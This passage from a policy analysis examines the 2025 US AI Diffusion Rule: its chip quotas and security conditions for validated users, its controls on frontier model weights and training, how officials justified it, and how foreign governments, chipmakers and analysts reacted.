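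BIS stated this 50% limit in the preamble without giving a reason for it. The most likely reason is that officials wanted the largest clusters to stay on American soil and worried that cheap power or foreign subsidies would draw them away. Fear of smuggling is a poor explanation, because BIS let companies ship unlimited numbers of chips to those same allies under AIA. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), a client alert, describes the rule as partly a response to growing interest in AI exports from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had their own ambitions. It interprets the requirement to keep 75% in the top tier as an attempt to extend the dominance of the United States and its allies in AI infrastructure.

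The 7% limit also has a more defensive explanation. A government can seize a data centre on its territory or threaten to cut off its power. If no middle-tier country held more than 7% of a company's computing, none could do the company very serious damage. BIS required validated users to have procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, so it was thinking about this danger.

These percentages applied only to companies that accepted universal status, and only to chips that those companies owned, so capacity rented from a local owner did not count. An American company that did not want universal status could have put all its chips in Norway under AIA.

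### The national user's quota

BIS gave national users an absolute quota instead of a percentage. Each company could have 633 million TPP, or about 40,000 H100s, installed in a country in the first quarter of 2025. The quota rose by 20,000 H100s each quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 each quarter after that, reaching 5.064 billion TPP, or about 320,000 H100s, for the whole of 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant the quota to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. Its forecast was quite good. The first quota was about a fifth of the size of the largest data centre Epoch AI had recorded in February 2025, and the second-quarter quota was about a fifth of the June record. By November 2026, the quota was 270,000 H100s, a little over a fifth of the nearly 1.2 million at the largest site. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, a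 site one-fifth the size of the largest is about 16 months behind it. But BIS kept the quota flat during 2027, so by the end of that year it would probably have fallen to about 7% of the largest site.

BIS did not limit how many national users a country could have. Five approved companies in the United Arab Emirates could together have owned 1.6 million H100 equivalents there in 2027, 32 times the country cap. We don't know how many companies BIS would have approved, but the rule as written allowed a middle-tier country to become a major location for AI computing through its own companies.

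Universal status would have let the largest companies place more chips in one country than national status, but smaller companies fewer. In the last quarter of 2025, a national user could have had 100,000 H100s in one country. A universal user could have placed up to 7% of its chips there, so it would have needed about 1.4 million worldwide to match that limit. According to figures from Epoch AI and Stanford, the five largest American owners had an average of about 2.4 million each, so 7% would have been about 170,000. A company with one million could have placed only 70,000.

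The largest American companies could have outbuilt any single local rival, but a medium-sized one could not have. BIS also let top-tier companies apply for national status, which would have suited those with fewer chips. The bigger difference was that a universal user's allowance grew automatically with the company, while a national user had to wait for BIS to publish a higher number.

### The conditions a company had to accept

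Both kinds of user had to meet guidelines from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which required their data centres to have security controls consistent with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. An assessor recognised by FedRAMP had to certify this every year. BIS also banned windows in the area housing the servers, and required either guards on patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

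Companies had until January 2026 to meet the main security standards. After that, they had to store the weights of controlled models on dedicated devices and limit how much data could leave through any connection to them. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

These conditions all address theft, but others required companies to separate themselves from China and the rest of the bottom tier. A validated user could have no ties, including research agreements, to military or intelligence bodies covered by the export rules. It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from bottom-tier companies. It also had to follow American limits on outbound investment, even if it was a foreign company not otherwise bound by them.

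The supply-chain condition was partly about security, since a supplier could hide a weakness in networking equipment. But a Gulf company that accepted it would also have stopped buying Chinese AI chips, so the condition also served the commercial interests of American chipmakers. The text alone is not enough to separate these motives.

BIS also required validated users to make sure that nobody used their chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. These users had to report every six months how many controlled chips they had at each facility. A foreign company could have owned a data centre under these terms, but the US would have supervised it continuously.

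### The control on model weights

The weights control had its own entry in the list of controlled items, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed in November 2026. It covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later training such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task. BIS used operations as a rough measure of capability and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

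Companies based in the top tier could receive controlled weights under AIA. BIS applied a presumption of denial to companies based anywhere else.

Export law usually treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States. BIS waived this rule for permanent employees of top-tier companies, whatever their nationality. An Indian engineer at an American laboratory could therefore have worked with weights that an Indian company could not obtain.

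BIS exempted open-weight models completely, as the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explained. BIS reasoned that publishing model weights helped small companies and safety researchers, and that the benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. The exemption also covered people who adapted a published model, as long as their additional training used less than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or a quarter of the moving threshold, whichever was higher.

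That threshold moved because BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than developers would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that published model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for example, closed models trained with fewer would have been exempt, because a thief could download something as good.

Any developer in the world, including a Chinese one, could have raised the threshold by publishing a sufficiently strong model. If a laboratory in Beijing had done so, American companies would have been free to send comparable closed models to India or Brazil. BIS accepted this because it saw no point in controlling what everyone could already get.

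However, the exemption would have been hard to apply, because the number of operations needed to match a published model depends on whose methods one assumes. BIS observed that closed developers often got more capability from the same amount of computing. Exporters could classify their own models or ask BIS, relying on guidance or on an opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy.

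### Models trained in other countries

BIS used a new foreign direct product rule to extend the weights control to models that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced chips under American export jurisdiction. Because the rule for chips had also become worldwide, the control would have covered almost any frontier model trained on Nvidia hardware.

A French company that trained a closed frontier model in Paris could therefore have sent the weights to a company in Tokyo under AIA. To send them to a Polish company to run on its own servers, it would have needed an American licence, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. Washington would have decided which foreign customers could hold a copy of a model that the French company owned. The company could have avoided the control by publishing the weights, but its competitors would then have had them too.

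BIS did not limit how many chips allies could buy for use at home, or how capable a model they could train there. But it gave their governments no say in where those models went, even when no American company had helped to develop them.

### Where companies could store weights and train models

A top-tier company could store controlled weights in any middle-tier country if the facility met the main security standards. An American company could have kept its best model in Kuala Lumpur and served Malaysian customers from there. A Malaysian company with an equally secure data centre in the same city would have faced a presumption of denial if it had asked for the same weights. It could have housed them only if a top-tier company operated the facility.

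The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was stricter about training. Its guidelines barred validated users, both American and local companies, from training controlled models outside the top tier without permission. They could still fine-tune a controlled model there, using up to a quarter of the operations in its original training.

The table compares what an American company with universal status and a Malaysian company with national status could have done with a data centre in Malaysia.

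| Activity in Malaysia | American company | Malaysian company |
|---|---|---|
| Install advanced chips | Up to 7% of its worldwide computing | Up to 320,000 H100 equivalents by 2027 |
| Train a controlled model | Only with BIS permission | Only with BIS permission |
| Store a controlled model's weights | Yes, in a secure facility | Presumption of denial |
| Run other models for customers | Yes | Yes |

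The training ban mattered more than the quota. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 320,000 H100s would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about nine days. A national user would therefore have had more than enough chips to train a controlled model, and only the conditions on its status would have stopped it.

The ban applied only to controlled models, so a national user could have trained any closed model below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. As published models improved and the threshold rose, it could have trained larger ones. In effect, BIS let these companies build private models about as good as the best one anyone could download. It is less clear whether they could have trained a larger model they meant to publish. BIS wrote that nothing in the guidelines should prevent intentional publication, but a model's weights are unpublished during training.

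### Remote use of models and chips

Besides leaving APIs unrestricted, BIS let validated users rent out computing power for inference (running a finished model). Under the guidelines, BIS would prohibit these services only if the United States put equivalent restrictions on computing resources at home. This committed BIS to treating data centres abroad no worse than American ones in this respect, although the commitment was weaker than a treaty or statute because BIS could have changed the guidelines.

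For training runs above the threshold, the limits on renting out computing power depended on the provider. A validated user needed permission to train a controlled model for a customer based outside the top tier. This condition covered the provider's whole corporate group, wherever the chips were. An American cloud company that accepted universal status to build in Malaysia would therefore have had to turn away an Indian customer who wanted to train such a model in Virginia, unless it got permission.

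An American provider without validated status had more freedom with its domestic data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not forbid training models there, but under its red flag guidance the provider had to ask whether the customer meant to take the finished weights abroad and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

The rule also limited the privacy of remote use. Validated users had to keep logs of how customers used their systems, and national users had to send BIS a list of their customers twice a year.

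### Whether BIS shared services and kept ownership

BIS let middle-tier companies own very large data centres, set no limit on how many companies could qualify, and scheduled an eightfold increase in their quotas. It also restricted how much of their own computing American companies could put in middle-tier countries. A government that mainly wanted American ownership would probably have encouraged its companies to build there before local rivals could. So although the provisions above suggest that the United States shared the services of AI while it and its allies kept the ownership and the capacity to train models, that interpretation is too simple for data centres.

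BIS wanted most of the computing to be located in the top tier, which is a different aim from wanting American companies to own it. The percentages for universal users and the ban on frontier training both depended on location, and both restricted American companies. But location and ownership were connected in practice, because the largest owners were already American and their allowances would have grown with them while national quotas stayed fixed. The client alert that described an attempt to extend dominance was therefore right about the likely result, even though the rule left considerable room for foreign owners.

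The interpretation fits training better, but only for closed frontier models, since middle-tier companies could train smaller models and adapt open ones. The ban also seems to have had a gap. Read literally, the guidelines would have let a Malaysian company with national status in Germany train its own controlled model in its German data centre. It would have faced a presumption of denial only when it tried to transfer the weights to Malaysia. BIS may have overlooked this, or may have relied on its power to refuse such companies national status.

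The interpretation best fits the rules on frontier model weights. A middle-tier company could meet every security standard, accept American inspections, give up Chinese suppliers and still face a presumption of denial. An American or French company in the same city, with the same guards and software, needed no licence. Since the physical risk of theft would have been about the same, BIS must have cared about who held the weights.

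There is a security argument for this, since a government can put pressure on a company based in its territory, and BIS may have trusted the French government more than the Malaysian one. But the binding article also applied the presumption of denial to a Malaysian company that wanted to hold the weights in France, where French courts and police would have had authority over the site. The preamble suggested a presumption of approval for any destination in the top tier, so the drafters may not have intended that result. If they did, it is strong evidence that they wanted only companies from a small group of countries to hold frontier models.

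The exemption for open weights is the best evidence that BIS did not want to keep these capabilities from the middle tier permanently. BIS chose not to ask for a power to restrict publication, and it tied the control to the best model with published weights, so that closed models would become available to the middle tier as open ones caught up. But a closed model would have become available only once anybody could download one about as good, and by then it would have been worth much less. BIS set no date by which a middle-tier company could have held a frontier model's weights.

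## What the Biden administration said the rule was for

Biden officials were open about wanting the United States to stay ahead in AI. In the week they released the rule, they wrote that training of the most powerful models should stay in the United States and a few allied countries. They were much less open about withholding the weights of frontier models from companies in friendly countries such as India and Poland, and the White House's summary of that restriction could easily mislead readers.

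### The reasoning in the preamble

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began its reasoning with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress declared that national security requires the United States to "maintain its leadership" in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. BIS therefore didn't need to argue that American leadership was a proper aim of export controls. The word "leadership" in the rule's preamble is fairly weak evidence of what Biden's officials in particular wanted, because any agency using the law had a reason to repeat it.

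Citing the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment of February 2024, BIS then wrote that AI models could support advanced military and intelligence work, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, strengthen offensive cyber operations and assist in mass surveillance. As an example, it said that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give a non-expert instructions for making a weapon and help when a step went wrong. The Department of Homeland Security had raised a similar concern in April 2024 about governments as well as other groups.

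These dangers were mostly in the future. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was about double what developers had used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the control on model weights did not yet apply to any model.

BIS also wrote that advanced models could bring large economic and social benefits "in the United States and across the globe". It mentioned healthcare, education, food and climate change, as it had in its October 2024 rule on data centres. But it made these benefits conditional on the models being held by "validated entities operating under secure conditions".

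With this condition, BIS extended its argument about terrorists and hostile governments to justify vetting almost everyone. A hospital in Brazil doesn't want to build a chemical weapon, but somebody might steal a model from it. The risk of theft is a good reason to require guards, audits and background checks in any country, including the United States, but a poor reason to refuse weights to a company that has passed all those checks just because its parent company is in Warsaw.

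### What officials told the public on 13 January

The White House wrote in its fact sheet that the United States must not offshore AI and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The metaphor fits a wish to spread the benefits of AI, since a railway carries other people's goods, but it also fits a wish to control access, since the railway's owner sets the fares and can close the line.

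Officials gave longer explanations in a press release from the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the government had a responsibility to "preserve and extend American AI leadership" and to make sure American AI could benefit people around the world. He said the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries".

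Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would protect the most advanced AI from adversaries without stifling innovation or American technological leadership. She treated export controls as a possible threat to that leadership, whereas Sullivan thought they should extend it. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, spoke of spreading frontier AI responsibly across the world. Commerce's emphasis probably differed because it hears from exporters every day, while the National Security Council spends more of its time on rivals.

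Sullivan and Raimondo also spoke to reporters by telephone, according to *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security* (Stoddart, 2025). Sullivan said many leading developers expected AI to exceed human capabilities "in fields from physics to biology to electrical engineering" very soon. If officials believed this, even a lead of a year or two would have seemed well worth protecting. He wanted to preserve American leadership "particularly vis a vis strategic competitors". The word "particularly" means he could also have wanted a lead over friendly countries, but one adverb in a spoken remark is weak evidence. Raimondo said the focus was on the most advanced models and the largest clusters, which supports the view that BIS designed the country cap with large clusters in mind.

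BIS's press release also promised that secure and responsible foreign companies would have access to the most advanced American models and to the large clusters needed to train such models, which is hard to reconcile with Sullivan's statement. Under the articles, a Malaysian company that accepted every safeguard could have owned a large cluster. But it would have needed permission to train a controlled model there, and BIS would normally have refused it the weights of a controlled American model. The promise was accurate only if "access" to a model meant using it through an API. BIS may have meant that, but a Malaysian minister reading the press release could reasonably have expected more.

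### Executive Order 14141

The day after BIS released the rule, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It directed federal agencies to help companies build AI data centres on government land. Biden told the Departments of Defense and Energy each to identify at least three suitable sites, if possible, by 28 February 2025. He wanted frontier data centres operating on them by the end of 2027, which is also when BIS's quotas were due to expire. The government planned to help build very large clusters at home during the same three years it planned to limit them in most other countries. The two policies clearly complement each other, although the dates may match only because both teams planned about three years ahead.

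Biden wrote that the order would keep companies building future frontier AI "here in the United States". Sullivan had mentioned allies the day before, but Biden did not in that sentence. The omission is natural in an order about domestic construction and doesn't contradict Sullivan. But together with the rule that American universal users keep half their chips at home, it suggests that officials preferred the United States even to close allies when they had the choice.

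The order defined a frontier data centre as one that could, within a reasonable time, develop a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art at that moment. Under this definition, the frontier moves every year, so a government that always keeps frontier training at home can share much older technology without ever sharing the lead. In its FAQ on the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) similarly said it wanted to reduce the risks from the unchecked spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters "at any given time". Neither Biden nor BIS gave a date when this concern would end.

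Biden also said that building at home would keep the country from relying on foreign infrastructure to develop and run powerful AI. The day before, his administration had announced that the world's AI should run on American rails. Officials clearly understood the risks of relying on another country's data centres, so they can hardly have overlooked those risks for Malaysia or Brazil. Their motives need not have been sinister, since most governments dislike depending on others but are happy to have others depend on them.

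The order may also explain an odd term in the fact sheet, which required governments to cooperate on clean energy if they wanted their chip cap doubled. In the order, Biden required builders to match new AI infrastructure with new clean electricity, and wanted the United States to lead the world in running data centres on clean energy. The term may simply have extended this domestic policy abroad.

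### What officials said after leaving office

Former officials could speak more freely, but they also had a record to defend. Ben Buchanan, a former White House special adviser on AI, defended the rule at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in April 2025, while the Trump administration was deciding what to do with it. *'Nvidia has done just fine'* (Combs, 2025) reported that Buchanan said computing power was fundamental to AI and that the United States and its allies had an extraordinary advantage in designing, producing and using it, so "we should be careful where we send this".

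Buchanan was arguing for keeping an advantage, and his argument applies to honest buyers as much as to smugglers. He was more direct about this than BIS had been in the preamble.

Buchanan also denied that the controls had hurt American companies, pointing to Nvidia's share price and the enormous demand for AI chips. He may have been right about the older controls, but this evidence could not show how much the Diffusion Rule would have hurt companies, because in April 2025 they did not yet have to comply with its caps.

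He said more about the thinking behind chip policy in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He described a small group of officials who arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. He said his own view "was always maximalist", but someone in Sullivan's position had to balance other concerns. He thought preeminence in AI was a very important goal for the United States. But he said a lead in computing power only "buys us time", and he would give the government no credit for a lead it failed to use.

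Buchanan divided the competition with China into three parts: making the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security. The second part included winning the global market and winning over developing countries. A clinic in Kenya benefits from using an American model, and in Buchanan's account the United States also gains on China when Kenya's government chooses an American supplier. Generosity and competition would often have led officials to the same policy, so we can learn little from their promises to share about which mattered more.

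The interview covered topics from cyber operations to the Pentagon's use of AI, and when Buchanan discussed chip controls, he mostly meant those on China. It is therefore better evidence of how these officials thought about computing power than of why they capped chip sales to Malaysia or Switzerland.

*Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (March 2026), an interview in The Wire China, describes a "Sullivan doctrine" of staying several generations ahead of China in advanced technology, especially semiconductors and AI. That is the outlet's summary, but it matches a September 2022 speech in which Sullivan spoke of keeping as large a lead as possible in certain areas. Officials therefore did not invent primacy as an explanation after the rule failed.

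The 2022 goal also makes the rule's three tiers look more deliberate. Officials wanted China several generations behind, while BIS set its allowances for vetted companies in the middle tier about one generation behind the frontier and put no limit on how far allies could go. The comparison is rough, because a generation of chips is not the same as a generation of AI models, but the tiers do seem to rank countries' access by how much Washington trusted each one.

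The Wire China also cites Sullivan's slogan "small yard, high fence", which meant strong protection for a small number of technologies. The Diffusion Rule fits the slogan only in part. BIS added just one new item, model weights, so the number of controlled technologies was still small, but the restrictions now applied to about 150 countries with which the United States had no dispute.

### Comparing the claims with the provisions

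The table sets the five main claims beside the provisions described in the two previous sections.

| Claim | Provisions that carry it out | Provisions that cut against it | Did officials admit the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible diffusion | Security standards for data centres and stored weights | No duty on top-tier developers to test models for dangerous abilities | Yes |
| Preventing diversion to China | Headquarters test, direct shipment, checks on chip location | No limit on the number of small buyers in a country | Yes |
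| Keeping frontier training in the United States and allied countries | Limits on training elsewhere, location limits for universal users | A possible gap for middle-tier companies with data centres in allied countries | Yes |
| Sharing benefits | Unrestricted APIs and open weights, small orders without a licence | Presumption of denial for frontier weights, one cap for countries of every size | Yes, but they played down the limits |
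| Predictability | Published quotas to the end of 2027 | No later quotas, and country caps filled first come, first served | Yes |

**Responsible diffusion.** BIS wanted people to see the rule as AI safety policy. Its list of public statements on the rule included Raimondo's speech at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study the risks of advanced AI. But the rule mostly protected models from theft and did little about the risks a model posed while its owner controlled it. A company that exported frontier weights to an ally had to ensure that the recipient would store them securely. This requirement did not apply to an American developer that kept its weights in Virginia, because it exported nothing. The omission is weak evidence about officials' sincerity, since BIS regulates exports and has no general authority over AI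 laboratories. Biden did call for better security at laboratories in his executive order.

BIS was willing to inconvenience even allies to **prevent diversion to China**. According to Perkins Coie, a companion rule of 16 January 2025 allowed many advanced chips to be sold to allies without a licence only if an approved or authorized company had designed them. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from using intermediaries to order chips from foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs.

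The rule was less strict about small orders. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the annual allowance of 1,700 H100s was more than research and small businesses typically need, and that a buyer could use several shell organisations to collect large numbers of chips. It suggested an allowance of about 300. Officials whose top priority was preventing smuggling could have chosen a figure like that without affecting most universities. The White House instead promoted the larger allowance as a way to speed up sales.

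Officials also did not claim that they would cut China off completely. The White House said it would stop countries of concern from using American chips abroad to train advanced AI, but would still permit general uses "from telecommunications to banking". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also kept an exception under which sellers could send China certain chips that were less powerful or not meant for data centres, if they notified BIS first. In the articles, reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS added a requirement that sellers disclose whether the chips would go into a cluster and how powerful it would be. The speeches and the articles both concentrate on large-scale training.

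**Keeping frontier training in the United States and allied countries.** Official statements matched the legal text most closely on this aim. Sullivan's sentence in the press release nearly summarizes the articles, and BIS printed the 75%, 50% and 7% limits for universal users a few paragraphs below it. The White House fact sheet was less precise. It mentioned only the 7% limit and described the purpose as "keeping frontier training at home", although the rule let French and Japanese companies train any model they liked in their own countries.

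Officials announced that the United States and a few allies would keep the infrastructure for training the most powerful AI, and they wrote limits that would have had roughly that effect. Critics who present the wish for primacy as a hidden motive are therefore wrong that it was hidden. Officials said less about the American position relative to those allies, and they gave no reason for the 50% limit in either the press release or the fact sheet.

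Officials most clearly understated the rule's severity when they described its restriction on model weights. The presumption of denial covered every company based outside the top tier, including any that BIS had trusted with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. But the White House listed the restriction among the steps "against countries of concern" and said that it applied to transfers to "non-trusted actors".

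BIS came closer to the truth in its press release, where it wrote that exporters would need authorization to send these weights to "a broad set of countries". But it did not mention that it would normally refuse. Nobody concealed this presumption of denial, which readers could find in the rule itself or in a law firm's summary, but it was absent from the two documents that journalists and foreign ministries were most likely to read.

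The White House also gave a generous estimate when it wrote that 7% of a universal user's computing power would probably amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". By the estimates used earlier, the world had about 5.2 million H100 equivalents when the rule appeared. Even if five American companies had owned all of them in equal shares, 7% of each company's share would have been about 73,000. The claim made sense as a forecast for later years, or as a total for several companies or countries, but the White House did not say which it meant.

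Officials did not promise that the middle tier would ever catch up. The Carnegie Endowment observed that the rule offered governments a way to raise their caps but did not mention the possibility of joining the favoured group. A government that expected to share the technology fully one day could easily have said so, even without giving a date. Officials may have had no such plan, or they may have wanted to save the offer for negotiations.

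**Predictability.** The 2018 law requires export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely" and flexible, so BIS had to claim that its rule was both predictable and flexible, regardless of its actual aims. In the FAQ, it presented the quotas as a three-year roadmap for industry. It said it was not yet setting quotas for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing.

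A company planning a data centre needs to know about more than the next three years. Companies without validated status faced further uncertainty because applications were handled first come, first served. Buyers could see from the running totals on BIS's website how much of a cap was left that day, but not how much would be left when BIS reached their applications. The White House described universal status as "enduring", but on the press call the same day Raimondo said she fully expected the next administration might make changes in response to comments.

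### The audiences for these statements

These statements show the justification the government wanted on record, and officials were addressing several audiences. The White House told companies that the rule would streamline licensing and told allies and partners that it would give them clarity. It also cited ten months of discussions with members of Congress from both parties, industry and foreign governments, a useful point to make when critics were saying the administration had rushed the rule out.

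The most important audience may have been the incoming administration, which could keep the rule or discard it. One official on the press call said the effort had bipartisan support. A February briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) reports that the Biden administration had indicated it consulted Trump's team. Talk of American leadership would probably have appealed to that team more than talk of healthcare in poor countries. Biden's officials may therefore have stressed primacy partly to save the rule. If so, they exaggerated how much primacy mattered to them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Sullivan had committed himself to a large lead more than two years earlier.

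The promises to share benefits deserve less weight for a similar reason: officials had just put about 150 countries in the middle tier and needed to reassure them. Statements that were bound to disappoint somebody deserve more. Sullivan let India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates know that the infrastructure for frontier training would be in other countries, and BIS admitted that it had not set quotas for 2028, although the industry wanted certainty.

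Officials were less direct about bargaining. The Carnegie Endowment described the rule as partly a framework for using AI exports as leverage over "geopolitical swing states", which would adopt American technology standards and protections in exchange for chips. The White House described the same offer in terms more suitable for those governments, as a way to "cultivate an international ecosystem of shared values". Both descriptions fit a deal in which a government changed its export controls and received up to 50,000 more H100s.

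## How governments, companies and analysts read the rule

The White House presented the rule as a way to share American AI safely, but few outsiders read it that way. Governments outside the top tier mostly saw it as a ranking of America's friends, and chipmakers expected it to reduce their sales. Analysts largely agreed that BIS wanted to keep the most powerful AI in the United States and a few allied countries, but disagreed about why and about whether the countries left out would turn to China.

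### The governments outside the top tier

The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected on the day BIS released the rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Virkkunen and Šefčovič had already raised their concerns with Biden's officials and looked forward to talking to Trump's.

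Part of the Commission's job is to protect the single market, which BIS had divided between ten favoured member states and 17 others. Members of the European Parliament also complained about this division, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate that February. The news report *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) described fears among people working on AI in Europe that the controls could derail plans to train models on European supercomputers.

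Poland protested more sharply. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, called the decision "incomprehensible" and said Washington did not understand that it had a loyal ally in Poland, according to *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), a report from the Polish state news agency PAP. His ministry said nobody had consulted it. The White House had claimed ten months of discussions with foreign governments, so these either left out Poland or went through other ministries.

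Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, said Poland was using less than 10% of its cap, or fewer than about 5,000 H100s, and that the cap would not halt Polish AI development in 2025 or 2026, according to Notes from Poland (2025). He was worried about the longer term, while Gawkowski was worried about Poland's rank. In December 2024 an industry source had warned the Carnegie Endowment that country caps could become a "trustometer", an explicit measure of how much the United States trusted each government.

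Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist who had led a state-funded Polish AI institute, concluded that middle-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". For closed models, the rule's limits on training and on the transfer of weights largely support his conclusion.

Poland also asked why it was in the middle tier. Standerski said the outgoing administration could not give a specific reason, according to a March 2025 news report reposted by Froggyweb. The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, complained that the classification was not transparent, according to Digitec. Swissinfo reported that Switzerland hired Akin Gump, a law firm and large lobbying firm. PISM (2025), a Polish foreign policy institute, also found the criteria for the top tier unclear.

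CSIS thought Washington saw Eastern Europe as a diversion risk. If that was why it left Poland off the list, officials could have told Warsaw what to fix. They may have said nothing to avoid insulting an ally, or they may have had no separate reason for each country because they mainly wanted a short list.

India had more at stake than Poland but said less in public. Its government was still evaluating the effects three days after the release, according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025). Indian analysts disagreed about how much the 50,000-chip cap mattered. The Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) pointed out that Indian companies could exceed it through national validated status and other routes, though this would require continued talks between the Indian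 and US governments. An executive from an American chip company expected India to pass 50,000 chips soon, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of a discussion at a conference there that April. The main view in India was that the rule would hold back American companies' data centres in the country, which the two governments had recently agreed to encourage.

The executive's forecast was plausible. CSIS described a plan by the Indian company Reliance to build a 3,000-megawatt data centre campus for $20 billion to $30 billion. By the estimate used earlier, all the chips allowed under India's cap would have needed only about 35 megawatts.

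There is less evidence from Israel. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, records that Israel convened an emergency panel on its exclusion. A senior Israeli researcher responded by calling for a clear national AI strategy.

These governments all wanted more chips and a better rank, so they had reason to call the rule unfair whatever its purpose. Their complaints are most useful as evidence of how little Washington had explained. They complained about chips because the rule did not restrict AI services. By June 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily (2026), Virkkunen was again calling Europe an economic opportunity and "not a security risk", this time about access to American models.

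### The companies and what they stood to lose

Nvidia objected most loudly, in a blog post that called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret, Fortune (2025) reported. The post praised the first Trump administration and argued that the government had wisely left the design and sale of mainstream computers to industry. Nvidia had over 80% of the market for these chips. It earned more abroad than at home, with 17% of its revenue coming from China, according to Fortune. The rule changed little for Nvidia's sales to China, so the new risk was to its sales in countries like India and Malaysia. Nvidia would therefore have opposed the caps whatever BIS intended by them.

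John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said the rule would hurt American chipmakers by giving up strategic markets. Virtualization Review (2025) reported that his association and SEMI, which represents makers of chip-manufacturing tools, had complained to Biden in a letter.

Oracle, which rents out computing power, called the rule the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. In February, Oracle (2025) described it as "incomprehensible and unworkable" but added that industry did not oppose greater export controls in this area. The company's main problem was probably the restriction on where it could build. It had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS expected that investment to take the company over the 7% limit for a single middle-tier country.

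Microsoft had also lobbied against the rule before its release, and it later urged the Trump administration to lift the restrictions on a group of American allies, a narrower demand than Nvidia's. But Microsoft had something to gain from the rule too. It had waited months for licences to send chips to the United Arab Emirates, and universal status would have spared it much of that delay.

Anthropic, which develops closed-weight models, supported the rule. It told the Commerce Department in comments that the rule gave America the opportunity to "solidify and grow its global lead". *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic's post summarising the comments, called the country's advantage in computing power essential to its security and prosperity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*, writing with Matt Pottinger,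 a former Trump official. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had also urged Biden to go ahead.

Anthropic buys computing power and doesn't sell chips, so the caps would have done it little harm. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* noted that developers of closed models also have a business interest in limiting challengers abroad, especially in China. McKay's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations for Stronger* reported that Anthropic approved of the rule because it helped ensure that the AI buildout "happens in America by American firms". "In America" fairly describes the location limits, but "by American firms" overstates the rule, which let middle-tier companies own very large data centres.

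Sankowski and Anthropic both thought the rule would keep frontier AI development in the United States and a few other countries, although Sankowski feared exclusion from frontier AI and Anthropic had no reason to. Their agreement is better evidence of what the rule would have done than anything Nvidia or Oracle wrote about it.

### What the analysts had to work with

Before BIS released the rule, the Carnegie Endowment spent three months interviewing dozens of policymakers, company staff, academics and foreign officials about AI exports. It described three strategies that Washington might follow:

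- **Control:** keep the most advanced chips and models within a small club of allies.
- **Diffusion:** sell American technology abroad as quickly as possible, before competitors can establish themselves.
- **Leverage:** trade access to chips for concessions from each government.

Supporters of control and supporters of diffusion disagreed mainly about timing. People who expected AI to transform military and economic power within a few years tended to favour control, because even a short lead could be decisive. Others compared AI to electricity, which took decades to change economies. They thought the country that used AI most widely would win, and that restrictions would mostly lose American companies customers. In December 2024, Carnegie thought the Biden administration was leaning towards leverage.

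These interviews make the Carnegie article the best outside evidence of what officials were debating, although it could not show which arguments had won. Analysts who wrote after January 2025 mostly worked from the published rule, so their agreement about its purpose adds little to what the text shows. Nor were they fully independent. In her CNAS report, Egan thanked Sam Winter-Levy, who worked on Carnegie's analyses, and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND for comments on her draft.

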